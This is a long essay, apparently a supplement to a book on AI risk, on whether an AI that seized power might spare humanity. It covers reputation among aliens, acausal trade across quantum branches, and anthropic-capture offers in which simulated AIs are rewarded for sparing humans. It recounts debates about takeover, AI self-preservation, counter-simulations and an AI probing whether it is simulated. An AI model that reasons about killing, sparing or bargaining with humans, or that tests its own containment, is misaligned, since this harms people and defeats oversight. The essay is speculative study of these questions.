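Unlike the colonial powers, the AI might start with no record, and its first betrayal could then hurt its reputation more than one more betrayal would hurt a country that nobody fully trusted. But it would already have seized power from the humans who built it. An audience that knew this would probably not think much worse of the AI for keeping everything afterward.

### Which breach would count

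If the AI killed its creators when they were harmless and it could have spared them with almost no sacrifice, potential partners would learn that it doesn't respect the lives of anyone weaker. But they would learn very little about whether it keeps its own agreements if it let humans live and ignored a sharing pledge they had made with each other.

Suppose the illustration above is about an AI that kills everyone, and that ignoring a pledge it never made is only a thousandth as likely to put a partner off as the killing is. The expected loss from ignoring the pledge then falls from one part in a million to one part in a billion. That is 100 million times too small to justify handing over a tenth of everything.

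The AI would also gain most of the available goodwill by making the small sacrifice of letting people live freely on Earth. Aliens who found them there would already know that the AI could share space with weaker beings. Giving those people 10% of the galaxies might reassure the aliens a little more, but the AI would have to give up at least 100 million times as much.

So an AI that took over and worried about its reputation among aliens would probably leave humans alive, and perhaps leave them the Earth, whatever any pledge required and even if nobody had signed one. A pledge would matter more if the AI itself had made it, because partners want to know whether it keeps its word. Even then, reputation would give the AI a reason to keep the promise only if partners found out about it and dealing with them was worth more to the AI than the share it had promised.

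## Whether civilizations that survived could pay for us

The AI could also trade with people it will never meet. If history has many versions and humans keep control of advanced AI in some of them, the survivors there could use some of their resources to advance the goals of AIs that took over elsewhere, provided those AIs spared their own humans. Nothing could pass between the two sides, so this would be an acausal trade, based only on what each predicts about the other.

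Most versions of the proposed trade assume the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate branch of history. Each branch has a measure, its weight relative to the others, which is used like probability in a bet. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi, Soares and Greenblatt argued at length about whether the trade could work.

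### How the trade would work

Suppose an AI that took over wants as many paperclips as possible, the usual example of a goal that humans don't share. Suppose also that in another branch, humans built an AI that does what they want, and they now control all the resources within reach.

These survivors, with help from their own AI, work out which other AIs people like them might have built and how each would treat its humans after a takeover. They make some paperclips for the paperclip-loving AI only if they predict that it would spare its humans. That AI predicts that they follow this policy. If it spares people, it makes slightly fewer paperclips in its own branch, but the survivors make some in theirs. If the gain is larger than the loss after weighting each branch by its measure, the AI gets more paperclips overall by letting people live.

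This would work only with some kinds of AI. The AI has to value paperclips wherever they are. If it wanted only to stay switched on, or to keep its own reward high, objects in a branch it can't reach would be worthless to it. It also has to follow some form of logical decision theory. Nothing it does to the humans in its power can cause anyone in another branch to pay, so under causal decision theory it would ignore the offer. And the payment has to depend on its choice. If survivors paid every AI regardless, the payment would give it no reason to treat the humans in its power any better.

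Greenblatt raised a problem of timing. An AI that spares people makes most of the sacrifice during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be able to predict what anyone in another branch would do. The survivors would know this, and if they concluded that the AI's early choices couldn't have depended on theirs, they would have no reason to compensate it. The AI could avoid part of the problem by scanning everyone's brain, killing them, and deciding later, when it was clever enough to evaluate the trade, whether to revive them, though most people would not consider this being spared.

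Survivors would have reason to give up galaxies for us only if each extra galaxy matters less to them the more they have, and if they care about people outside their own branch. A few galaxies make little difference to people who hold billions, while the Earth is everything that people in a branch ruled by an AI could hope to keep. This is the same insurance that the two rivals agreed to give each other, with branches in place of chances. Survivors who value every extra galaxy equally, however many they have, would gain nothing from it.

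One participant thought the trade would work even if only one world were real, as long as both sides followed updateless decision theory and so chose as if they didn't yet know which world they were in. Another said that he cared only about the real world and saw no reason to act as though he cared about other worlds. If the survivors took that view, and thought their own branch was the only real one, they would keep their resources.

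### What the survivors would have to pay

Let p be the measure of the branches where humans survived, and 1 − p the measure of those where an AI won. Each victor gives up a fraction c of its resources to spare its humans, so together the victors give up c(1 − p). If the survivors spend a fraction f of their resources on the victors' goals, the victors gain pf. A victor with linear values comes out ahead only if pf is greater than c(1 − p), so the survivors must pay at least

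f = c(1 − p)/p

where f is the fraction of everything the survivors own. This assumes that all branches have equal resources and that survivors can make what an AI wants as efficiently as the AI could.

For an Earth share, c is about a billionth. If p is 0.1, each surviving branch has to compensate the victors in nine others, so the survivors need to give up nine billionths of what they own. If p is one in ten billion, they would need to give up ten times everything they own, so the trade fails. Uploads take only about a trillionth of the victor's resources, so even when p is one in ten billion, the survivors would need to give up only 1% of what they own. The table adds an intermediate case and the two cosmic shares.

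| Share for humans in every other branch | Survivors have measure 0.1 | One in a million | One in ten billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival share, as uploads | 9 trillionths | 1 millionth | 1% |
| Earth share | 9 billionths | 0.1% | 10 times everything they own |
| Cosmic share of 1% | 9% | 10,000 times everything | 100 million times everything |
| Cosmic share of 10% | 90% | 100,000 times everything | 1 billion times everything |

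Soares accepted almost the same condition. He agreed that if humanity survives in one part in X of reality and offers one part in Y of its resources, the offer is worth something to the AI when 1/(X × Y) is more than the AI gives up by preserving people.

Matolcsi's original offer of ten planets for one would often be too small, as he knew, because even a year's delay would lose the AI about three galaxies. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory in the meantime, he put the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million, and thought survivors could easily give up one part in ten million. If the people alive today divided the reachable universe equally, 80 of their shares would cover that loss, or 720 with p at 0.1.

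People with diminishing returns can gain far more from this trade than they lose. With the square-root values from the earlier example and p = 0.1, survivors who give up resources to secure an Earth share in every other branch lose some value, but the gain in those branches is about 63,000 times as large.

However, the trade can't increase the total that humans have. If the survivors give up the smallest acceptable share, they keep p(1 − f) and humans elsewhere receive c(1 − p), for a total of exactly p. If humans win in a tenth of branches, they can have everything in those branches or a tenth of everything in all branches, but on average no more than a tenth. One commenter reached a similar limit from bargaining theory, arguing that if Bob would almost certainly lose a fight over a pie, he can expect to negotiate for a share only about as large as his chance of winning. Habryka likewise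 said the trade multiplies the benefits of solving alignment but can't replace them.

If survivors are common, they could therefore in principle buy a cosmic share for us, but they would have to give up a large part of their own future. People with square-root values who didn't yet know which branch they were in might agree to that. Matolcsi wouldn't, because he wants the trade to keep his friends and their children from dying, which doesn't require galaxies. He would give an AI ten planets for leaving people free on Earth, less if it killed some of them in the takeover, and only two if it kept them as uploads. He might add ten more for improvements to life on Earth that both he and its inhabitants accepted.

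Survivors also couldn't easily pay an AI to be gentle while it was still fighting for control. The AI would want about 1% of the universe to give up even a one-percentage-point gain in its chance of winning. With p at 0.1, paying that would take roughly 9% of everything the survivors own. Matolcsi accepts that his proposal wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons if they brought it closer to victory.

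### Whether survivors are too rare

Soares's main objection was that p might be tiny even if our chances look reasonable. Someone can think humanity has a 20% chance of keeping control of AI without thinking that humans keep control in 20% of branches. Someone who has never looked up the thousandth digit of pi might give it a 50% chance of being odd, but the digit is the same in every branch. Soares suspects that the outcome for our civilization is also settled many times over, and that we don't know which way.

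Soares imagined that we are 75 even-odds quantum events away from surviving. The survivors would then have a measure of 2^-75, or about one part in 4 × 10^22. One star is a similar fraction of all the stars within reach, so survivors who paid everything they owned would struggle to buy one star for everyone else. He later explained that he meant 2^-75 as the threshold for buying a star, not as an estimate of our prospects.

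The real threshold is stricter than this because the AI gives up mostly time. By the formula, survivors run out of resources when p falls to about c. That happens after only 30 even-odds events for an Earth share and after 40 for uploads.

Matolcsi found it very hard to believe that the outcome could be settled to one part in 2^75 even five years in advance. A war could destroy Taiwan's chip factories, or the president of El Salvador could hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalize the experiments. It would be strange if the many paths like these had so little combined chance of changing the result. Matolcsi also asked why Soares, if he believed the outcome was so settled, worked on AI safety instead of buying malaria bed nets, where he could calculate how many lives he would save.

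Greenblatt turned this into an estimate. Suppose Soares is 35, and that an AI takeover would be at least one part in ten billion more likely if he had never existed, since he should probably work on something else if his effect were smaller. A little quantum randomness 35 years ago determined whether he was born, and it could equally have produced other people as useful as he is. So among branches that split off 35 years ago, survivors should have a measure of at least about one in ten billion, vastly more than 2^-75. Many people over 50 would exist on both sides of such a split, and they might care what happened to the other versions of themselves and their children.

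He made a similar calculation for branches that split off ten years ago. A change in the weather could spare Soares an illness and give him one extra week of work in a 20-year career. That would reduce the risk by about one part in ten trillion.

Soares replied that people can sensibly try to affect an outcome that physics has already settled, as long as they don't know what it is. He said his work matters in the worlds where the result depends on it, which needn't be the worlds where we lose. But he agreed that 75 quantum events would very likely be enough to save us if they could begin 50 years ago, because they could change who was born. His best guess was that a doomed Earth would need more than 75 if they began today, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. He was more confident that almost no branch that split off after people heard the AI's factories approaching would contain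 survivors.

Greenblatt's argument is persuasive against 2^-75, but it doesn't establish a p high enough to save the Earth. He admitted that one surviving branch in ten billion would be "rough from a trade perspective", and by the formula that is a tenth of what saving the Earth would require. At one in ten trillion, the survivors couldn't offer enough even for uploads. These figures are minimums, based on what a single person's career might change, and p could be much higher. Greenblatt also wasn't sure how to make the argument exact, because his estimate averages over worlds where Soares's work is very useful and worlds where nothing would help. The dispute therefore leaves p in a huge range that includes both values at which survivors could offer enough to save us and values at which they couldn't.

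### Rescuers from farther away

If close branches contain too few survivors, more distant ones might contain enough, but Soares saw a tradeoff. People in branches that split off recently care most about us, but if we are doomed, nearly all of them are too. Survivors are easier to find in branches that split off long ago, but they may not think of us as the same people. He mentioned a friend who tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and mourned that a different person would get to eat it.

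Distant survivors would also have many more doomed populations to consider. In the formula, (1 − p)/p is the measure of the people who need saving divided by the measure of those who can pay. If rescuers from farther away take on more populations, both measures grow, and the price rises only if the measure of the doomed grows by a larger factor than that of the rescuers. Matolcsi made this point when he said that only the ratio of saved worlds to failed ones matters.

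Greenblatt suggested counting every species that evolved naturally. If such species control 1% of all resources across the branches and spend a millionth of that on saving others from AIs, they could offer one part in a hundred million, about ten times what an Earth share requires. Soares doubted that humans survive in anything like 1% of the branches that split off within the last 12,000 years. He was willing to grant the 1% for evolved life in general, but he didn't expect aliens to spend a millionth of their resources on saving strangers when they could help species more like their own.

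Greenblatt answered that aliens might pay for us as insurance. Imagine three planets of equal measure, each with an independent 50% chance of losing to an AI. Each population would give up to a thousandth of its future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that keeps control of its AI will pay the AIs that took over the others to spare their inhabitants. Everyone then survives unless all three planets lose, so each population's chance of dying falls from a half to an eighth.

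Soares thought this would be poor insurance for the civilizations more likely to survive. He argued that people don't share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumor. They might give to his fundraiser, but that is charity. Greenblatt replied that everyone would have wanted to join the pool at the age of ten, before they knew who would smoke.

The pool also works only if its members' fates are fairly independent. If the three planets always win or lose together, pooling doesn't help, because each still has a 50% chance of dying. Greenblatt thought the pool could still work. Even if an AI takeover is 85% likely, and we are in the worst tenth of the worlds where it happens, he would expect more than one in a thousand similar civilizations to keep control. At one in a thousand, the survivors could buy everyone else an Earth share with a millionth of their resources.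 Soares worried that alignment might be so hard that every civilization like ours fails, in which case a pool of them would have no survivors to buy shares for the rest.

### Guessing what the AI wanted

The survivors can't see the AI that won elsewhere, so they don't know what it wants. Soares pointed out that one victor might make paperclips, another might make giant gold obelisks, and the list of possibilities is very long. One commenter supposed that specifying an AI's goals takes 100 bits, which would mean about 10^30 possible AIs, far too many for any one civilization to pay.

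Matolcsi answered that the survivors in each branch could use a quantum lottery to choose one kind of AI and spend their whole payment on its goals, so no civilization would have to pay every kind. If there are a thousand equally common kinds, each wins in a thousandth of the lost branches and receives the payment in a thousandth of the surviving ones. Both sides of the trade shrink by the same factor, so the price stays the same.

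The lottery does need to match the AIs that people actually build. If only half the payments go to goals that real victors have, the price doubles, and if one in a thousand does, it rises a thousandfold. Soares at first thought the mismatch would be far worse, because he expected survivors to have trouble telling civilizations that had really fallen from ones that merely could have. Similarly, it is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the gas molecules in a room, but very hard to describe only those that could have come from gas that began in one corner. If survivors were left with 50 bits of uncertainty, only about one payment in 10^15 would reach a real AI.

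Matolcsi replied that the AI would be just as uncertain about itself, because it couldn't tell whether people had really built it or the survivors had only imagined it in detail and simulated it. If every AI in this position accepted the deal, AIs as a whole would get more of what they wanted.

The two men then tried to agree on terms for a $100 bet, to be settled by judges. During that discussion, Soares conceded that his argument had been "straightforwardly incorrect". He accepted that AIs should take such offers if the simulations were convincing and the AIs couldn't predict any difference between their own values and those of the simulated AIs. He also accepted that survivors could avoid guessing altogether if they found a real alien species about to lose control of its AI and used that as their sample.

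Survivors might also be unwilling to fund what the AI wanted. Matolcsi wouldn't object to paying an AI that filled its planets with rats on heroin, but he would refuse to fund an atrocity. He hoped to find substitutes in such cases, so that an AI that loved hunting foxes might accept 30 planets of robot foxes instead of 10 planets of real ones. But he thought some AIs might have goals so bad that no compromise was possible, and the trade would give those AIs no reason to spare anyone.

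### Other bidders, and other uses for the resources

The victor might also get offers from others besides humans. Soares imagined an AI in another branch that would make two planets' worth of paperclips if the victor made one planet's worth of staples. If the victor could get that rate for any planet it gave up, it would want at least that rate for the Earth, and the survivors would have to double their offer.

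Matolcsi thought few bidders would compete for the Earth itself. An AI with linear values wouldn't give up several planets to get one, but many humans would gladly do so to save their world. Greenblatt considered it possible but unlikely that some aliens would offer a great deal to perform rituals on the original humans. Competition for uploaded humans is even less of a problem, since the AI can copy them and satisfy several bidders at once.

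The survivors may have better uses for their resources than paying for us. Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, much as two people can have more fun in the same room than in separate rooms. If so, survivors would lose more by shrinking their own civilization than others would gain by having a small one.

Matolcsi was baffled by this objection. Many people think giving up a few planets to save the Earth somewhere else is obviously worthwhile, and those who disagree needn't contribute. If the people alive today divided the universe equally, then with p at 0.1 the shares of 72 of them would cover an Earth share in all the other branches. He added that anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children, but wouldn't give up a billionth of the future to prevent it, should admit that the children aren't their main concern.

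A harder problem is that survivors could help with fewer resources by creating new people at home. If p is 0.1, nine Earths are lost for every one that survives. Trading with the AIs to get those nine back would take nine billionths of the survivors' resources, or about 180 galaxies. Building nine new Earths and filling them with similar people would take nine planets. Habryka wasn't sure that he would prefer to save the originals. Soares thought that distant members of an insurance pool might choose to run copies of the dead instead of compensating an AI for letting them live.

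Survivors would pay the AI only if they cared about the original people staying alive where they are, since someone who only wants more happy people to exist would choose the new Earths. Matolcsi conceded that this preference may not be fully coherent, and said he had become more sympathetic over the past year to the view that only the total amount of good matters. But he still gave his more ordinary moral intuitions far more than a hundred-millionth of the weight in his decisions, which he thought was enough for the trade. It is also uncertain whether survivors would still feel this way long after the danger had passed.

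### Cooperation without a chosen partner

The trade described so far requires each side to predict what the other would do. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) proposes a looser arrangement that extends Hofstadter's superrationality to agents with different goals. In a large enough universe, many agents probably think about cooperation in similar ways. If one of them decides to help the others' goals as well as its own, that is evidence that the rest have decided the same. They can therefore all do better by acting on a compromise between their goals, without studying any particular partner.

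An AI that took part in the compromise would spare humans if the compromise gave enough weight to human survival. The same condition applies to an AI that cares slightly about humans, except that here the weight comes from other agents' wishes instead of the AI's own. For an Earth share, human survival would need to make up about a billionth of the compromise. A cosmic share of 1% would need far more support, from agents who wanted humans to have galaxies and not just to live.

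None of this applies unless the AI values what happens in places it can never reach, thinks that enough distant agents share its way of deciding, and treats its own choice as evidence of what they will do. An AI that follows evidential decision theory, which favors the act that would be the best news about the world, would treat its choice this way, and some logical decision theories have similar implications. An AI that follows causal decision theory would ignore the correlation between its choice and theirs.

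Even an AI that accepted the argument might think its decisions resembled only those of other AIs that had overthrown their creators. If none of those AIs cared about humans, they could cooperate perfectly and still kill everyone. Humans would do better if the AI also thought its decisions resembled those of AIs built by surviving civilizations, since those AIs would bring human wishes into the compromise. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* gave a rough guess of 15% for the chance that humans would survive through something like Oesterheld's proposal.

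### Whose bargain it would be

Matolcsi thinks people today would be partly responsible for any rescue, because if we would give up resources to save others if we survived, that is evidence that more fortunate people like us would do the same for us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. In Soares's view, the child and the fireman may reason a little alike, but the child deserves almost none of the credit.

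Matolcsi replied that the comparison fails if the rescuers are close copies of people now alive, because their decisions would resemble ours much more than a fireman's resemble a child's. How closely they resemble us again depends on when the surviving branches split from ours, and Soares's comparison fits better if they split long ago.

Soares came to accept that the share of aliens who would rescue us out of something like a contractual obligation is "not vanishingly small", but he still expected most rescues, if there were any, to depend on what the rescuers happened to want. People who say they would save aliens from an AI don't usually add that the aliens must have been willing to save us, and he argued that this shows kindness rather than a bargain. He still advised people to expect "oblivion" after a takeover.

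Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to save people. He guessed that if kind outsiders hadn't already paid for most of what could be bought, insurance had about a 35% chance of making a difference given his own view of the risks, and 20% given Soares's.

The victor has no reason to care why anyone pays it, so it would spare the same people for the same number of paperclips whether the payment came from a kind stranger or an insurer. It also wouldn't care whether those people had once signed a sharing pledge, unless the survivors made honoring the pledge a condition of payment. The survivors would then have to cover the full amount pledged. If humans had won in a tenth of branches and wanted every victor to honor a 10% pledge, they would have to give up 90% of what they owned.

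## Whether the AI would fear that it is in a simulation

Trade between branches works only with an AI that cares about places it can never reach and follows some form of logical decision theory. Survivors might also be able to influence AIs that don't meet these conditions, by simulating worlds like ours and rewarding any AI in them that treated its humans well. An AI that had just taken over would then have to wonder whether its own world was one of these simulations or base reality, which nobody is simulating.

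### Nelson's promise

Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea back to at least 2007, when Rolf Nelson posted a proposal on a mailing list. Nelson imagined that by 2040 people would have built either a friendly AI or a rogue one whose only goal was to calculate some number C to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI would turn the whole Earth into a computer to do this, killing everyone.

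Nelson planned to promise publicly that if the friendly AI came first, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that people might have built instead, with the same goals and observations. He would run the copy until it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity. He would switch it off before it finished calculating C if it chose to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it rewrote itself to be friendly. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read about the promise, and it couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy.

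For example, suppose the real AI is certain to finish the calculation if it destroys humanity, and a simulated copy that tries to do so never finishes. Either one has a 99% chance of finishing if it spares humanity. An AI that thinks there is a chance h that it is the copy then has a 1 − h chance of finishing if it attacks, so it should spare humanity whenever h is more than 1%.

This AI is easy to influence because it wants one limited thing, a calculation, which is just as real inside a simulation. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would be harder to influence, since it might not count simulated paperclips.

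Nelson also promised to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then act as if he had made that one. In the blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he described the plan as a possible last line of defense, with a small but not negligible chance of working.

Nelson later came across a similar idea about humans, published by the philosopher Adam Elga in 2004, and wrote about it in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In Elga's example, the villain Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should give in, but he was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson guessed that Elga himself would not give in.

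Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "anthropic capture". The EA Forum defines this as a way of controlling an AI in which the AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward.

### Ten planets for one

In Matolcsi's 2024 version, humans have built an AI that does what they want and have spread through much of the universe. They use a small part of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. These simulations only have to fool an AI that is barely clever enough to take over the world. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, they could let life evolve on real planets under a fake sky and watch through tiny robots.

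When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the survivors watch what it does. To earn the reward, it has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, without otherwise harming people. It then has to rewrite its code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop humanity from destroying itself. If it does all this, the survivors reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use as it likes, within limits such as a ban on torture. If it harms people instead, the survivors stop it, and it can expect at most a server to run on.

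The AI also forfeits the planets if, before binding itself, it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, for example by building much smarter successors or by colonizing so much of space that the survivors would struggle to simulate it all. Without this rule, an AI could settle thousands of stars, conclude that nobody would bother to simulate so many, and then take the Earth. The rule requires an AI in base reality to commit itself while it is still unsure, and to remain committed once it is sure.

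An AI may find it hard to bind itself and its successors reliably, because doing so is a version of the alignment problem. Matolcsi would let the AI take as long as it needed, and points out that it would want to solve the problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

We can now work out when an AI with linear values should accept. Let h be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in one of these simulations, and assume for now that the only alternative is base reality. By sparing humans, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one planet, the Earth, if it isn't. It gains on average if

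10h > 1 − h

which means that h has to be more than 1/11, or about 9%.

More generally, if the AI assigns probability h to being in a simulation, and sparing humans would lose it an amount L in base reality, the reward must exceed L(1 − h)/h to persuade it. L can be much larger than one planet if sparing people also delays the AI's expansion. A year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of everything in reach, and on the lowest estimate that fraction is 200 million stars. If each star were worth only as much as a planet, an offer of ten planets would persuade the AI only if it were 99.999995% sure that it was in a simulation.

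The table shows the reward the survivors would have to offer in each simulation. The last column gives this reward as a fraction of everything in reach.

| AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a simulation | Reward needed if it would lose only the Earth | Reward needed if it would lose a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 planet | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 1 in 11 | 10 planets | 1 part in 500 million |
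| 1 in 100 | 99 planets | about 1 part in 50 million |
| 1 in a million | about a million planets | about 1 part in 5,000 |

Matolcsi treats ten planets as a made-up number and would offer more to an AI that cared about delay. He thinks survivors could easily give up one part in ten million, which is 500 times what the AI would lose by waiting a year, so an AI should accept that offer if h is more than about 0.2%. If the loss is instead his higher estimate, which allows for aliens, the reward is ten times the loss and the threshold is again one in eleven.

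### An offer that causal reasoners could accept

An AI that follows causal decision theory would ignore an offer from another branch. But if it might be in a simulation, the survivors might be watching it, in which case sparing people would cause them, in the ordinary sense of "cause", to hand over the planets. The AI only has to be unsure whether it is in a simulation and want something the survivors can give it. It doesn't have to think that its choice is linked to anyone else's.

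This is one of Matolcsi's main reasons for wanting to run actual simulations. He thinks the first AI to take over could well reason causally, which he considers very common among humans. One commenter disagreed about humans, citing how they respond to threats. But an AI might make choices differently from us anyway, and an offer that works under both theories is safer than one that works under just one of them.

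### Whether the number of simulations matters

Matolcsi suggested that survivors could run so many simulations that an AI would think it was probably in one. Soares replied that all that mattered was whether the survivors had enough resources to make the deal worthwhile for the AI, not whether they ran simulations or how many they ran.

To see why, suppose that survivors have a measure of p, and that in each surviving branch they run N simulations and offer R planets in each. The simulated AIs then have a total measure of pN, and the real victors have a measure of 1 − p. Sparing humans benefits an AI with linear values if

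pNR > (1 − p)L

where L is again what a real victor loses. N and R matter only through their product, which is the total the survivors pay. They could run a million simulations and pay ten planets in each, or run one and pay ten million planets, and the AI would have the same reason to accept. This is also the same condition as for a trade between branches without any simulations.

Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that maximizes expected value and follows updateless decision theory, but he wasn't convinced that the first AI to take over would be like that. People often ignore unlikely possibilities even when a lot is at stake, and an AI might too. If p is 0.1 and the survivors run one simulation, h is 10%. If they run a million, h is about 99.999%, which is much harder to ignore. He expected simulations to take few resources compared with the payments, so the survivors would lose little by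 spreading the same total payment over more simulations. He also thought they might need to run simulations anyway, to find out which AIs people tend to build and which of those spare their humans.

### Counter-simulations

One of Matolcsi's commenters suggested that an AI that wiped out humanity could also run simulations of many young AIs in the position it had been in, so that its younger self would think it was probably not in a human-run simulation. If the AI had been very likely to win, it would need far fewer simulations than the survivors would.

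For example, suppose humans win in 1% of branches and the winners in every branch run a million simulations. AI-run simulations then outnumber human-run ones 99 to one, so a young AI has only about a 1% chance of being in a human-run simulation, well below one in eleven.

However, the threshold of one in eleven applies only if base reality is the only alternative. In an AI-run simulation where nobody rewards or punishes anything, the young AI neither gains nor loses by sparing people, so it can ignore this possibility. It should spare them if 10h > b, where b is the chance that it is in base reality. In the example, h is about 10,000 times as large as b, so the AI should still spare people.

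To change this, the victor would have to reward its simulated younger selves for not sparing people. Matolcsi replied that it would struggle to offer more than humans, some of whom would give up far more for the Earth than it would. A paperclip maker would also have little reason to try, since any planets it gave to a simulated copy of itself would have become paperclips anyway. And if the humans' deal produces more paperclips overall, the victor should prefer that its younger self accept it. The commenter also doubted that either side would need an arms race, since an AI with a good decision theory would choose whatever led to the most paperclips.

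### Other simulators

The young AI might also be in a simulation run by someone with no connection to humans. Michael Vassar, commenting on *Things that could go wrong*, suggested that the AI might find that some other kind of simulation is more likely than the kind in which friendliness is the best policy. Soares saw no particular reason to expect simulators to give a paperclip maker extra resources for being nice to humans.

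Matolcsi answered that the AI would ask who would want to simulate Earth when advanced AI arrives. The descendants of Earth are an obvious answer. These could be humans or AIs that replaced them, but he thought humans had at least as much reason to run such simulations. He doubted that many other explanations would be as plausible as simulation by a successful humanity.

The other simulators matter less than their number suggests, because those who don't care what happens to the simulated humans don't affect the AI's choice, just as the AI-run simulations didn't. The offer fails only if enough simulators would reward an AI for harming people or penalize it for sparing them. If such simulators were as common as the human ones and also offered ten planets, the two offers would cancel out, and the AI would take the Earth for its own use. Nobody has shown that such simulators are common, but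 they can't be ruled out.

Vassar also worried about tiny chances of infinite rewards. The AI might think it could get an infinite reward only in base reality, or only in some unlikely kind of simulation, and any such chance would outweigh ten planets. This objection is hard to answer, though an AI that reasoned this way would have trouble with almost every decision.

### Doubts about the survivors

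An AI might think that humans like us would never have succeeded, and so couldn't be simulating anyone. Matolcsi suggests three ways to address this. The survivors could simulate civilizations even less competent than ours, so that an AI facing an incompetent humanity would suspect that more competent versions existed elsewhere. They could simulate worlds with a much smaller universe, so that the AI would suspect that the simulators had far more to give than it could conquer. Or they could interfere with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chances. A real AI that calculated a very low chance then couldn't trust the result.

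The AI might also doubt that the survivors would give it what they promised. Vassar pointed out that humans might be unable to commit themselves in advance, and Wei Dai made the same objection to Matolcsi. Dai compared a promise on behalf of one's distant future self to a child's vow to spend any future wealth on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would honor a solemn vow to spend one hundred-millionth of their money on action figures, and that he was asking for a similarly small share. Dai thought this fraction would matter much more to future people who valued resources linearly.

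Another commenter suggested that a young AI that didn't know what the survivors would do might put the chance at 50%. An offer of ten planets would then be worth five, and the AI should accept it if h is more than one in six. Doubt about the survivors therefore means the offer has to be larger, but it doesn't necessarily ruin the deal.

### AIs that want only to survive

Some AIs may have no use for galaxies. Matolcsi considers AIs that care only about surviving, protecting their reward signal, or finishing one large but limited task. He thinks humans could get much more from these AIs than from a paperclip maximizer.

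He would ask such an AI to build a successor that was aligned with humans but would also protect the old AI, and then to hand power to that successor. An AI that did this in a simulation would be certain to survive. One that spared people but kept power would have a 50% chance of surviving, and one that harmed people unnecessarily would have at most a 25% chance.

Suppose an AI wants only to survive. In base reality, it is certain to survive if it keeps power and 99% likely to survive if it hands power to humans. In a simulation, handing over power raises its chance of survival by 50 percentage points. If h is the probability that it is in a simulation, it should hand over power when 0.5h > 0.01(1 − h), or when h is more than about 2%. Humans would then get nearly everything, rather than just a share of the cosmos, in return for keeping one AI running.

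An AI that seeks reward might also be good at working out what distant simulators want. Matolcsi compares this to predicting which actions humans will approve of, which such an AI already has to do in training. The simulators are harder to predict because the AI has never dealt with them.

However, Matolcsi admits that other beings could offer an AI similar distant rewards, and that for most AIs it would probably be a mistake to give everything to humans. An AI that took over could even make such an offer itself, by conquering the universe, running many simulations of its own early life, and letting every copy live forever. Unlike a paperclip maker that gives planets to itself, it would actually improve the chance that a young AI in its position survived. Matolcsi doesn't know whether an AI would prefer this to handing over power. He still expects it to leave people alive on Earth, because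 that takes very few resources and would help it if humans were running the simulation.

The offer could also tempt an AI to take over just to be rewarded for giving power back. To prevent this, Matolcsi would save the original version of any highly capable AI that chose not to scheme and instead let its developers change its goals. The survivors would revive the saved version outside the simulation and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then gave power back.

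### An AI that ignores the possibility

In *Things that could go wrong*, Nelson listed several ways an AI could end up ignoring the offer even if it had a lot to gain. The AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation. Its developers, who believed their own world was real, might build in the assumption that the AI's world was real too. Or the AI might have evolved to act as though it wasn't in a simulation, because this was useful. Nelson thought an AI would be irrational in these cases, since AIs in its situation would do better on average if they took the possibility seriously.

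He also mentioned AIs whose goals concern only things outside any simulation, and AIs that refuse to let anyone manipulate them with rewards or punishments, even when going along would benefit them. Matolcsi's offer of real planets could still appeal to the first kind, but no offer would work on the second.

Matolcsi guesses that an AI that laughed off the idea that it might be in a simulation probably couldn't manage the complicated plot needed to take over the world. But he notes that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take an argument about simulations seriously, and an AI might be like them.

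Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could not fool a superintelligence about where it is. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another web supplement to their book, they discuss training an AI in artificial environments so that it never trusts that it has left them. They expect a smart AI to see through this easily. They allow that a superintelligence might worry "a little" about being in a larger simulation run by more advanced beings, but they think this would have little to do with whether humans had first put it in small ones.

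Matolcsi agrees that people can't build a convincing simulation with today's technology. His proposal depends on what a civilization spread across galaxies could do to an AI that had only just taken over. The AI couldn't know what computers were possible outside its world, where even the laws of physics might be different. It might run enormous calculations to see whether its universe had a limit, a test that Nelson discussed, but under Matolcsi's rules it would lose its reward by trying this too early. The table of contents of *Message to Any Future AI* lists another reason for doubt, that simulations can have many levels. An AI that escaped from one simulation might still be inside another.

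### Why the survivors should pay and not threaten

Nelson's plan was partly a threat, because if the copy attacked, it would lose the only thing it wanted. One reader objected that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world, and then anyone who simulated it would see that threatening it was useless. Another reader answered that this wouldn't help the AI if humans were going to carry out the threat anyway.

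An AI that follows logical decision theory might ignore threats for a similar reason, since nobody gains by threatening an agent that is known never to give in. It has no such reason to ignore an offer that would leave it better off. Matolcsi therefore wants every simulated AI to be glad that the survivors created it. Even an AI that refuses to spare people gets a server, so by most goals it is no worse off than if it had never existed.

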